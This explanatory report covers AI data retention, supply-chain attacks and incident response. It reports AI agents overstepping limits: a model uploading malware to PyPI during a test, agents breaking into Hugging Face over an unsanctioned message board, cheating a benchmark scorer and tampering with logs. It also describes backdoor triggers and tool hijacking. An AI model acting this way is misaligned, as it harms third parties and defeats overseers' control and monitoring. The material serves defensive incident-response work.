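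An output filter also acts too late to protect the other copies. By the time it removes a sentence from the answer, the letter has already reached the model's host and perhaps its logs. If staff ask 200 questions a day that retrieve passages they shouldn't see, even a filter that catches 99% of the resulting leaks will let through two a day. A filter is still useful as a backup to the access check. If someone shares a folder with the whole organisation by mistake, the access check will treat that permission as valid, but the filter may catch the leak.

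Access checks can also fail when they rely on outdated permissions. If the index copied everyone's permissions in February, an officer who changed teams in March will keep the old access, so the software should check current permissions for every question. Saved answers can bypass the check too, for example if a clerk asks a question and the assistant reuses an answer it saved for a manager.

The DSK also wants access to depend on the purpose of a search. An officer who allocates flats and arranges repairs could have a separate role for each job, so that a search about a broken boiler wouldn't retrieve medical letters. This may mean splitting files that mix repair and health information before indexing them.

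A vendor that serves many organisations has to keep their data apart. If it stores everything in one database with a customer label on each passage, a single search that omits the label could return another customer's documents. Separate databases make this less likely but cost more to run.

Even with these checks, a model can combine a retrieved passage with something it learned in training, such as a news report about the tenant. The DSK warns that this could breach the limits on how an organisation may use her data, and that the answer may not show that the model combined the two.

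### Retention, training and deletion

Keeping logs for longer helps investigators but puts more data at risk. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, advises organisations to collect prompts, answers and index searches before an incident, and to keep them for at least as long as incidents typically go undetected. At 500 messages a day, a 30-day log holds 15,000 messages and a one-year log more than 180,000.

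One compromise is to delete the full text of each exchange after 30 days but keep a record for longer of who asked, when, and which documents the assistant retrieved. Investigators could still work out whose data had leaked, although they might not know exactly what the answer contained.

A contractual ban on training should cover prompts, uploaded files, answers and users' ratings, and should also bind the company that hosts the model. It should include "anonymised" copies. Providers often anonymise data before training on it, but the EDPB's contractors warn that identifiable data can remain in the training set.

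If the tenant asks the association to delete her letter and the association has to comply, it must delete the original file, the passages and vectors in the index, any saved answers, and copies in chat histories and logs, and get the vendor to do the same. Deleting data from backups may take longer, so the association needs a list of deleted items to remove again if it restores a backup. The DSK says index entries are easy to find and delete individually, provided the association knows which passages came from which document.

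Deleting data from a trained model is much harder, and the DSK considers people's rights over data in language models largely unsolved. According to IAPP's *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training, DPA discretion*, the EDPB regards a model as anonymous only if anyone is very unlikely to be able to identify the people in its training data or extract their data through queries. A model that fails this test still contains personal data, so the tenant's request could also cover the model. The association can avoid the problem by keeping her letter out of the training data.

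### What the customer can check

The association can test its own settings, but much of what happens inside the vendor's systems is hidden from it. The EDPB's contractors note that customers of closed models depend entirely on the provider's safeguards and can't easily verify them.

| Question | What the customer can check itself | What needs trust or an audit |
|---|---|---|
| What do staff send? | Logs of the approved service; web traffic to other AI services | Prompts in personal accounts on personal devices |
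| Do access checks work? | Sign in as a clerk and ask about a restricted file | Which of the vendor's staff can read the index |
| Does the vendor keep customers apart? | Search from a second test account for a phrase planted in the first | How the vendor's database enforces the separation |
| Does the vendor delete data on time? | The settings, and what disappears from view | Deletion from logs and backups |
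| Do people review the data? | The contract terms | The vendor's records of who opened what |
| Does the vendor train on the data? | The contract and account settings | What went into the training data |

A small customer is unlikely to get its own auditors into a large provider, so it will probably have to rely on an outside auditor's report. It should check that the report covers prompt logs and training data as well as the provider's general security.

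The association could also put an invented sentence in a test document and later check whether the vendor's new models can complete it. If one can, that is strong evidence that the sentence reached the training data, provided it appeared nowhere else. If none can, the association has learned very little, because a model can train on a sentence without memorising it.

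## Checking AI supplied by others

An organisation relies on its suppliers for much more than careful data handling. The housing association's repairs assistant might combine one company's hosted model, another company's search index and dozens of software libraries that strangers maintain. An attacker could tamper with any of these components or replace it with a fake, and a supplier could change it without notice or withdraw it.

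| Component | Tampering | Replacement | Change without notice | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone alters them to plant a hidden behaviour | A fake model appears under a similar name | The publisher puts a new file under the old name | The download site removes them |
| Dataset | Someone adds false entries | An attacker takes over a web address that the dataset links to | The linked pages change | The linked pages disappear |
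| Software library | Someone adds malware to a release | A fake package has a slightly misspelled name | An automatic update installs a new version | The maintainers stop fixing flaws |
| Hosted model | An intruder alters it at the provider | The provider sends requests to a different model | The provider updates the model or its safeguards | The provider or a government cuts off access |
| Connector | Someone alters the data it returns | A fake connector collects login details | A new version asks for more access | The service it connects to closes its interface |
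| Agent plug-in | Someone adds instructions to its description | A malicious tool uses a trusted tool's name | The developer changes what it does | The developer removes it |

A connector links an AI system to a data source such as a mailbox, and a plug-in gives an agent another tool. An attacker can sometimes replace a plug-in easily. In one example from Chang and colleagues, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a trusted database tool but with a higher priority, so agents that call the tool by name get the attacker's version.

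The main government guidance on these risks comes from eight national agencies, including the US National Security Agency (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*). Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), describes the March 2026 version as an expansion of an earlier publication. The full text, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. It recommends both ordinary supply-chain checks and measures specific to AI, and each organisation can decide which to do first.

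Cisco's framework has a more detailed list of threats. Chang and colleagues count 22 in four groups:

- Seven concern model files and the files packaged with them, such as code that runs when someone opens a model.
- Five concern manipulation of the model itself, through poisoned training data, altered weights or malicious add-on files called adapters.
- Five concern software packages and the sites that distribute them, such as fakes with misspelled names.
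- Five concern what happens once a compromised component is running, although the list for this group has six entries, including data theft and tampering with logs.

An incident will often belong in both the last group and one of the others, because the last group describes the results of a compromise. The taxonomy covers only attacks, so a team that used it alone could miss the risk of a supplier changing or withdrawing a model without malicious intent.

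### Compromised software packages

LiteLLM is a widely used Python library for sending requests to many companies' models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's own account by Dholakia and Jaff, says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* says any system that installed or ran them may have exposed its credentials.

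The maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, which they used to scan their software for security problems. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* reproduces their summary. The security company Integrity360 says the attackers then published the packages with a stolen PyPI token. Researchers found the malware in the PyPI packages but not in the project's public source code on GitHub, so a customer would not have found it by reviewing that source.

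Integrity360 says outside researchers discovered the attack at 11:48 because the malware accidentally made so many copies of itself that it crashed their system. This suggests that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for longer. The time doesn't quite fit the maintainers' account, since 40 minutes after the first release at 10:39 would be 11:19.

Pinning, which makes software install one exact version of a component instead of the latest, protected some customers. According to METU's copy of the summary, customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package with its own pinned components, were unaffected. Using Docker did not protect customers when attackers struck again on 21 October. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a compromised release pipeline sent version 1.107.0, which contained credential-stealing malware, to both PyPI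 and the Docker registry. Earlier versions remained safe, so a customer who had pinned a clean version would have avoided both attacks.

An organisation could also refuse to install any release less than a week old. This would have kept out the malicious versions in both March and October, because the maintainers removed them the same day. But attackers exploited the LMDeploy flaw within 12 hours of its announcement, so the rule needs an exception for urgent security fixes. The rule also relies on others installing new releases first and noticing the malware.

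Pinning and waiting may not help if a package is malicious from the start. VPNCentral's *Trojanized PyPI package hermes-px steals AI prompts* describes a package that was advertised as giving private access to AI models but secretly sent users' prompts and the answers to a database. All four of its published versions were malicious, so there was no clean one to pin. Checking the source before the first installation is better protection here. The association could require a named person to check who publishes a package and how long the project has existed. It could also allow its computers to install packages only from an internal store of approved ones.

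### What a signature proves

A hash can reveal changes to a file, and a digital signature adds evidence of where the file came from. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed that exact file.

After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed hashes for the versions its maintainers had audited, so customers could check their own copies. A hash taken from PyPI during the attack would have matched the malicious file. A signature can fail in the same way if the release pipeline signs packages automatically, because attackers who control the pipeline can get a valid signature for malware.

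The eight agencies warn that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication. They expect provenance records, which trace each change to a component since its creation, to be more useful. A record linking each LiteLLM package to its source code might have exposed the March releases, because the malware wasn't in the source. Such a record might not have helped in October, because the attackers had compromised the pipeline that would have produced it.

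A signature also can't show that a model has no hidden behaviour. Someone could poison a model's training data so that the model approves any invoice containing a particular three-word phrase, and the publisher might sign the model without knowing about the phrase. Testing is unlikely to reveal it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and trying a million a day would take more than 2,700 years.

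The agencies suggest some methods that don't require knowing the phrase. A developer can train several models on different data and investigate when one disagrees with the others, although the agencies consider this too costly for many low-risk uses. Removing some of a model's connections or training it further may also disrupt a hidden behaviour, but this often makes the model perform worse.

### Opening a model safely

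Opening a model file can compromise a computer before the model is used. Some file formats can contain instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer follows when it opens the file. An attacker can add instructions that install malware. The agencies cite 2025 research showing that such files still get past the security checks on popular sharing sites.

The simplest protection is a file format that stores only the model's weights and can't run code when opened. The agencies say such formats rarely have significant disadvantages. The weights can still contain a hidden behaviour, or pieces of malware for another program to reassemble.

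An organisation should first open new models and packages on an isolated computer with no real credentials and no route to other systems or the internet, because they may attack during the test. Scanning tools can help, but the agencies warn that it is hard to verify how well they work.

### A package published by an AI model

An AI model published a package that compromised one company's scanner. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret information. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

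The model found instructions in the fictional company's files telling new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. If the model published a package under that name, the company's computers would install it. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and first tried to get a phone number so that it could register an email address. It couldn't find money to pay for the number, so it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number, opened the PyPI account and uploaded malware.

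The package was on the real PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which routinely installed packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Checking packages this way is sensible, but the scanner evidently held credentials that worked on other systems and could send them over the internet.

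Anthropic first said that the model believed it was in a simulation, but withdrew that explanation in a later assessment, which also found that the model had published three versions of the package. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, but METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to carry out another.

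Mythos 5 was an actor in Anthropic's test, but the owners of the 15 systems encountered its work as a supply-chain component. They could have protected themselves without knowing that an AI had written the package, because the usual controls on unfamiliar packages would apply. An organisation can also search its own setup instructions for package names that nobody has registered. It should either register those names itself or make its computers look for them only in the internal store.

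### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds details of models and data. ABA Banking Journal's *CISA, G7 release guidance for AI software ‘ingredients list’* (2026) reports that in May CISA and the G7 countries published a list of the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA expects the list to grow.

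*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) explains that two established formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM), SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for a model's training data, origin, licence and integrity. It contrasts these with model cards, which mainly describe how well a model performs and what it is for. The paper compares a bill of materials to the ingredients list on food, and says a model card is closer to the nutrition label.

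The list is most useful when someone announces a problem. An organisation with 40 AI systems could search its bills of materials for the malicious LiteLLM versions in a few minutes. Inspecting each system by hand, at an hour each, would take one person a working week. The list has to include libraries that other libraries install, since a developer may have LiteLLM on a computer without having chosen it.

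A bill of materials doesn't show that any component is safe, and a supplier may leave components out. The supplier also has to update the bill with every release. For a hosted model, the customer may get little more than a name and version.

### Risks that combine across suppliers

Checking each supplier separately can miss problems that arise between them. Sheh and Geappen argue that an AI system's supplier risks can interact, and that the effect on the finished system may be hard to predict. They give the example of a hypothetical hospital chatbot that uses a specialist medical model but silently switches to a general one when the specialist is unavailable.

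Suppose doctors ask the chatbot 2,000 questions a day and the specialist model is unavailable 1% of the time. The general model would then answer about 20 questions a day. Both suppliers could be keeping their promises if one had promised 99% availability and the other had never promised medical accuracy. The danger comes from combining the two models and from the doctors not knowing which one answered. Sheh and Geappen suggest that the hospital forbid silent switching and require the chatbot to show when it is running without the medical model.

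Information can also get lost between suppliers. A test result might appear on a doctor's screen with the word "provisional", but the records system sends the chatbot only the number. Sheh and Geappen point out that the fault could lie with the company that hosts the data, the developer that didn't plan for the context, or the integrator that didn't pass it on.

Some large web datasets have a similar weakness because they are just lists of links. An attacker can buy an expired web address on the list and put poisoned text there for the next person who downloads the dataset. The publisher may never have stored the original pages, so it may not notice the change.

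To find these gaps, Sheh and Geappen divide the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and ask who creates, hosts and uses each. Their examples are hypothetical, and they leave testing the method to future work. But Anthropic's accident fits their argument. A separate company, Irregular, built the test environment, and Anthropic wrote the instruction saying it had no internet access. Each relied on the other's work, and neither noticed that the environment and the instruction didn't match.

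### Model changes and loss of supply

A customer can keep using an old version of a software library after a new one appears, but the provider of a hosted model decides how long an old version stays available. Before accepting a new version, the customer should run both on the same cases and compare the answers one by one. Suppose the old and new models each handle 190 of the association's 200 test messages correctly. The new model might have fixed eight old errors and introduced eight new ones. If three of the new errors concern gas leaks, the association shouldn't switch, even though the scores are equal.

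The association should also repeat the test regularly, in case the provider changes the model without saying so. The agencies note that the test data needs protection too, because a comparison with altered data is meaningless.

A supplier may be unable to warn customers before withdrawing a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer.

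The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days by McCann's (2026) count in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. He warns businesses not to expect everything to work as before, because of new safeguards and access rules, so customers had reason to test again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says companies may need to check who can indirectly reach the export-controlled models they use, for instance through an internal tool or an agent.

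A contract can require notice of model changes, and the agencies recommend including continuity requirements and audit rights. But a contract can't override a government order, so the customer also needs a fallback. Anthropic's other models kept working in June, so customers could have switched to one of those. Switching to another model from the same supplier wouldn't help if the supplier ended the relationship. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it plans to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes the coding agent involved in the PocketOS deletion.

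The fallback should not depend on the same company, model or government decision as the original. McCann also discusses restoring the models on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so buying Fable 5 through a cloud company would not have provided an independent supply. Software that switches between suppliers can also become a shared weakness. Attackers compromised one such tool, LiteLLM, twice in 2026.

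Keeping a fallback ready takes work, because the association has to test it, agree terms for personal data and adapt its instructions to another model. Suppose this takes 60 hours a year. If the assistant saves three minutes on each of 500 messages a day, losing it for 19 days would add 475 hours of work. The fallback would therefore be worth the effort if the association expected such a loss at least once every eight years or so. If the fallback saved less time than the original, such losses would have to be more frequent to justify it.

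### Open weights and hosted models

A customer can avoid some of these problems by downloading a model with open weights and running it on its own computers. The customer can then inspect more, but also has to do more of the security work.

| Question | Buyer of open weights | Buyer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed? | Compare its hash with the approved copy's | Repeat the same tests, and trust the version name |
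| Is there malware in the file? | Scan it and open it in isolation | Leave this to the supplier |
| Does the model have a hidden behaviour? | Test it and examine its internal workings, without certainty | Test its answers, without certainty |
| What data trained it? | Rely on the publisher's documents | Rely on the provider's documents |
| Is the surrounding software secure? | Check and update it | Check only the customer's side |
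| Can someone withdraw it? | Keep a copy, but expect no guarantee of future fixes | Arrange a fallback |

The agencies recommend that an organisation keep a registry of the model versions it has verified, tested and approved. An organisation that runs open weights can enforce this exactly, by refusing to load any file whose hash isn't in the registry. With a hosted model, it can record the version it approved, but only the provider knows which model answered a particular request.

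Sheh and Geappen say most makers of large general-purpose models take a "trust us" approach and give customers little or no way to trace the model's own suppliers. Customers who download the weights still have to trust the maker, because the file doesn't include the training data. In principle, a publisher could release the training data and the build instructions so that customers could recreate the model and compare hashes, but few customers could afford to repeat the training of a large model.

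## Responding to an incident according to role

A supplier's fault, an attack and an agent's own mistake can look the same in the first hour of an incident. Suppose the housing association's repairs agent emails the names and door codes of 14 tenants to an unknown address. An attacker may have instructed it to by email, the agent may have got a contractor's address wrong, or a new version of the hosted model may handle addresses differently. Staff can stop the agent's outgoing email and change the door codes without knowing the cause, but they need to find it before they let the agent send email again.

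### The first questions

The register shows which roles the agent holds, and so which causes are plausible. Six questions help to narrow them down:

- Did someone attack the AI system?
- Did someone use an AI system, either against the organisation or to do their job?
- Did the AI system act by itself?
- Did it expose personal or confidential data?
- Did a supplier's component fail or change?
- Who instructed the action, and whose systems or data did it affect?

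| What happened | Lead team | First containment step | Evidence to preserve | Whom to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attacked the AI (target) | Security | Block the route the attacker used | Inputs, retrieved text, model version, access logs | The supplier, if its product has the flaw; the police |
| An attacker used AI against the organisation (tool) | Security, with the team whose process failed | Freeze the payment or account | Messages, call records, malware and any AI keys inside it | The bank, the police, the AI provider |
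| Staff relied on a wrong answer (tool) | The manager of the work | Stop acting on the answer and look for others like it | The prompt, the answer, the source document, the approval | The people whom the error affected |
| An agent acted by itself (actor) | The agent's owner, with security | Suspend its credentials | Tool calls, refused requests, settings, logs from the services it used | Owners of every system it reached |
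| The system exposed data (data processor) | The data protection officer | Close the exposure and ask recipients to delete the data | Which records went to whom, and when | The data protection authority; the people in the records |
| A supplier's component failed (supply-chain component) | The owner of the supplier contract, with IT | Return to the last approved version or use the fallback | Version numbers, hashes, the bill of materials | The supplier, and customers who depend on the system |

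Several rows can apply at once. The door codes have leaked whatever the cause, so the data protection officer can start work while the security team looks for a hostile email. One person should coordinate the two, because the security team may want to preserve the agent's mailbox as evidence while the data protection officer wants to delete copies of the codes.

Responders need to ask the question about data separately because a system may leak data while working normally. The definition CISA used for an exercise on AI incidents, quoted in SecurityWeek, covered only incidents serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour. If an assistant showed one tenant's medical letter to another without any other fault, the incident would arguably fall outside that definition.

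Security staff often can't answer the other questions alone. Gartner analyst Craig Porter recommends including legal, compliance, HR, business owners and the people responsible for the model in triage, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. Porter also expects internal causes, such as oversharing and misguided AI behaviour, to account for at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. This is only a forecast, but a small organisation could reasonably expect its first AI incident to involve no attacker.

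Disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent, because the agent can act through many connected services. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents therefore wanted more work on revoking credentials and on containing agents based on what they are authorised to do, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The repairs agent's access tokens may stay valid after someone stops its software, so the association has to cancel the tokens too.

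In slides on preparing for AI incidents, Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends writing a containment decision tree in advance. It should show what the organisation can isolate without breaking its services, and the consequences of doing nothing. Drawing the tree for the repairs agent should reveal that disconnecting the whole mailbox would also hide reports of gas leaks. The emergency switch should therefore stop the agent from sending messages and making bookings, and pass incoming messages to a person.

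Investigators also have to copy the evidence before anyone rebuilds the system, because they may not be able to recreate the event afterwards. ExecutiveGov adds that suppliers may hold the technical records, and that workshop participants wanted contracts to cover incident notices, audit rights and access to evidence. If an association hasn't agreed such terms before an incident, its supplier may have no duty to hand over the model's logs.

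### The October 2026 key practices

The most detailed US guidance on autonomous agents is a set of ten voluntary practices, divided into five stages, that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026.

| Stage | Practices | A measure specific to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations |
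| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Keep the model's weights and its rejected tool calls; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
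| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Explain the agent's unsanctioned actions, as well as the systems it compromised |

National Law Review describes "training-safe recovery", a practice for incidents that happen while a model is still learning. If developers simply penalise the model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies want a recovery procedure that neither reinforces the misbehaviour nor makes it harder to detect. They also want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them, because an investigator's AI assistant could share the faults of the agent it is investigating.

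The guidance treats an AI system as the source of a control incident, and a system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both. If a laboratory's agent breaks into a shop's website without being told to, the laboratory has a control incident and the shop has a cybersecurity incident. A control incident can also happen without a break-in, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. The agencies use the term "near-miss" for events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but didn't.

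The agencies count an action that follows a prompt injection as instructed, even though the agent's operator didn't want it. They call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, and planted text is a direction from an attacker. They treat an intentionally backdoored model the same way.

This choice makes sense for responders, though the guidance doesn't argue for it at length. After a prompt injection, they need to find the planted text, remove it, and check which other agents read it. If nobody planted anything, they need to ask why the agent departed from its task and whether other agents with the same model and instructions might do the same. Immediate containment is much the same in both cases, so a team should suspend the agent's credentials even if it hasn't found the cause.

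The rule is less clear for mixed cases. A hidden instruction might tell an agent to copy one file, and the agent might copy it and then delete the logs without being told to. The agencies say only that they would not treat the injected action as the "primary cause" of a control incident. The deletion could still deserve a separate investigation, and the incident record should cover both actions.

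### NIST's plan to divide its guidance

NIST is considering a similar division in SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response. The plan comes from Internal Report 8621, which NIST published on 2 November 2026 about a workshop the previous May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says more than 400 people took part.

According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible Part B would cover misuse and malfunction. Part B would fill a gap, because a technically secure system can still give dangerous advice. Related guidance would cover training data, models, agents and the supply chain. NIST may also update its guidance on logs, but none of this has a deadline.

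Misuse will be hard to classify. In slides on the AI Incident Database, McGregor sorts events into accidents, security incidents and misuse, but argues that misuse becomes a security incident when a hosted model was not supposed to fulfil the request. If someone gets a chatbot to write ransomware, whether the event belongs in Part A or Part B would then depend on the provider's rules. If the provider had no rule against such requests, the event would be misuse only.

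Having two parts could also slow a response if teams try to choose one before acting. The repairs agent's email might look like a malfunction at first and turn out two days later to be the result of a prompt injection. NIST could avoid this by giving both parts the same opening steps.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, and the two companies had very different information about it.

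For Hugging Face, the agent was an intruder. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its logs. At a minute per action, one person would need nearly 300 hours to read them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. This helps in understanding the agents, but Hugging Face still had to close the same holes and replace the same credentials as it would after an attack by criminals.

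OpenAI could see its own agents but was slow to connect them with the attack. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports that the company found out when its internal investigation led it to ask Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had cut off the intruder without waiting to identify it, as any victim should.

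OpenAI published its first account on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards. They bypassed the controls that separated them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was the main cause.

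Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that the behaviour appeared in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in. Those earlier events look like near-misses in the agencies' sense, and investigating one of them might have prevented the attack. OpenAI's technical report claims that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had safeguards that could detect the incident but was not using them where it happened. The company plans to monitor its models' reasoning more closely and to centralise its incident response.

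The third account comes from outsiders whom OpenAI invited in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, with help from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

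The investigators and the early press accounts differ on the agents' motive. Fortune reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the ExploitGym benchmark. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Greenblatt (2026) says they found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI therefore needs to protect the scorer and the logs as much as the answers. Hugging Face has to check what the agents copied, whichever account is right.

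Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only 7 to 13 July, so they could not test OpenAI's account of what happened in May. To read every message and file on the message board while on site, the three investigators would have had to get through about eight a minute for eight hours a day, so they presumably relied on searches, samples or AI tools. METR has since called for deeper investigations that would trace bad behaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concedes that these could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

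The agents' coordination also makes the definition of "uninstructed" harder to apply. An agent that followed a plan on the message board was in a sense following an instruction, but the instruction came from another of OpenAI's agents, not from the operator or an outside adversary. The definition allows for incidents that involve "one or more" agents, so it seems best to treat the whole group as the source. Otherwise OpenAI would have to call the agent that wrote the plan uninstructed and the agents that followed it instructed.

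OpenAI's first reports of the incident were incomplete. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and clarified that some other incidents were separate. Dubach doesn't consider this a failure, provided each correction has a date and nobody silently changes the earlier claims. An early notice that four accounts have been found so far is more useful to a victim than a complete notice a month later.

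### Late notice and the Medicare portal

Hugging Face detected its intruder without OpenAI's help. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare website, waited much longer for information. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia about its agents' breach of the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened.

The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it took to report it, so the figure doesn't show that anybody withheld the news for that long. The delay affects the victim in the same way whatever caused it, because organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga co-founder who wrote the TechRadar article. An agency with that policy would have had six days left to copy the records of the breach itself. It would already have lost anything from more than six days before the breach, including records of any tests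 the agents had run on the portal a fortnight earlier.

Other delays were similar. TechRadar reports that a fabricated tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. If those companies had kept logs for only 90 days, they would have lost the evidence about a month before Google confirmed the breaches.

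Keeping every log longer would help, but MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a conflict between preserving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. An organisation can still delete the full text of conversations early if it keeps the record of who opened which file for well over 90 days.

Late notice also leaves stolen credentials usable for longer. If an agent copied a token that lasts a year, the agent or anyone who found its notes could keep using it throughout the 84 days. A victim that detects the theft on its own can revoke the token without waiting for notice, which is a good reason not to depend on notices from AI companies.

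### Do the practices neglect victims?

The Mitiga co-founder and chief operating officer argues that the October practices address only the laboratories, even though about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not identity, meaning records of which accounts, tokens and permissions an agent used. These records are often the only evidence a victim has.

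The complaint about audience is partly unfair, because the agencies said whom they were writing for. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the main concern is "pre-deployment, cutting edge" agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems that aren't public. The Mitiga executive quotes the agencies as saying that the practices may also suit deployers, but then describes the laboratories as the only audience.

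Under Practice 8, laboratories should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. Laboratories should also set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. A laboratory that followed this advice would have given Hugging Face much of the information it had to reconstruct from logs.

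A victim can also use existing guidance, because from its side an agent's break-in is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The current edition of SP 800-61, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, is for every organisation's response team and builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Under that framework, organisations should notify customers, business partners, the police and regulators as the case requires (myctrl.tools, *RS.CO-02—Internal and external stakeholders are notified of incidents*). The executive himself advises victims to report such an event as an intrusion.

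His point about identity logs is stronger. The agencies do recommend limiting each agent's access and revoking credentials after an incident, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. A laboratory that runs an agent in its own test environment can see the model's reasoning and every network connection. A company that rents an agent usually can't, because its supplier holds those records. The company's own sign-in and permission logs may be all it has, so it should add identity to the agencies' list of things to monitor.

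He also observes that, under the practices, a laboratory should revoke only the credentials it controls. The victim has to revoke the rest and then search for anything the agent left behind, such as a newly authorised app, a published package or notes for other agents. Under existing guidance, responders should look for a human intruder's back doors, but few would think to look for a note left for another agent. Mitiga, a security company, may gain if customers worry about identity logs, but that doesn't make its advice wrong.

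One weakness of Practice 8 is that the practices are voluntary, so a laboratory that tells a victim after 84 days breaks no legal duty by departing from them.

### Notification deadlines

Binding deadlines come from other laws, most of which apply whether or not AI was involved. The deadlines differ in length and, more confusingly, in which event triggers them.

| Rule | Who notifies whom | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
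|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller notifies the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours | The controller becomes aware of a personal data breach |
| GDPR | The processor notifies the controller | Without undue delay | The processor becomes aware of the breach |
| GDPR | The controller notifies the people affected | Without undue delay | The breach is likely to pose a high risk to them |
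| DORA, first notification | A financial firm notifies its regulator | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident | The firm classifies the incident as major |
| DORA, intermediate report | The same | 72 hours | The firm submits the first notification |
| DORA, final report | The same | One month | The firm submits the intermediate report |
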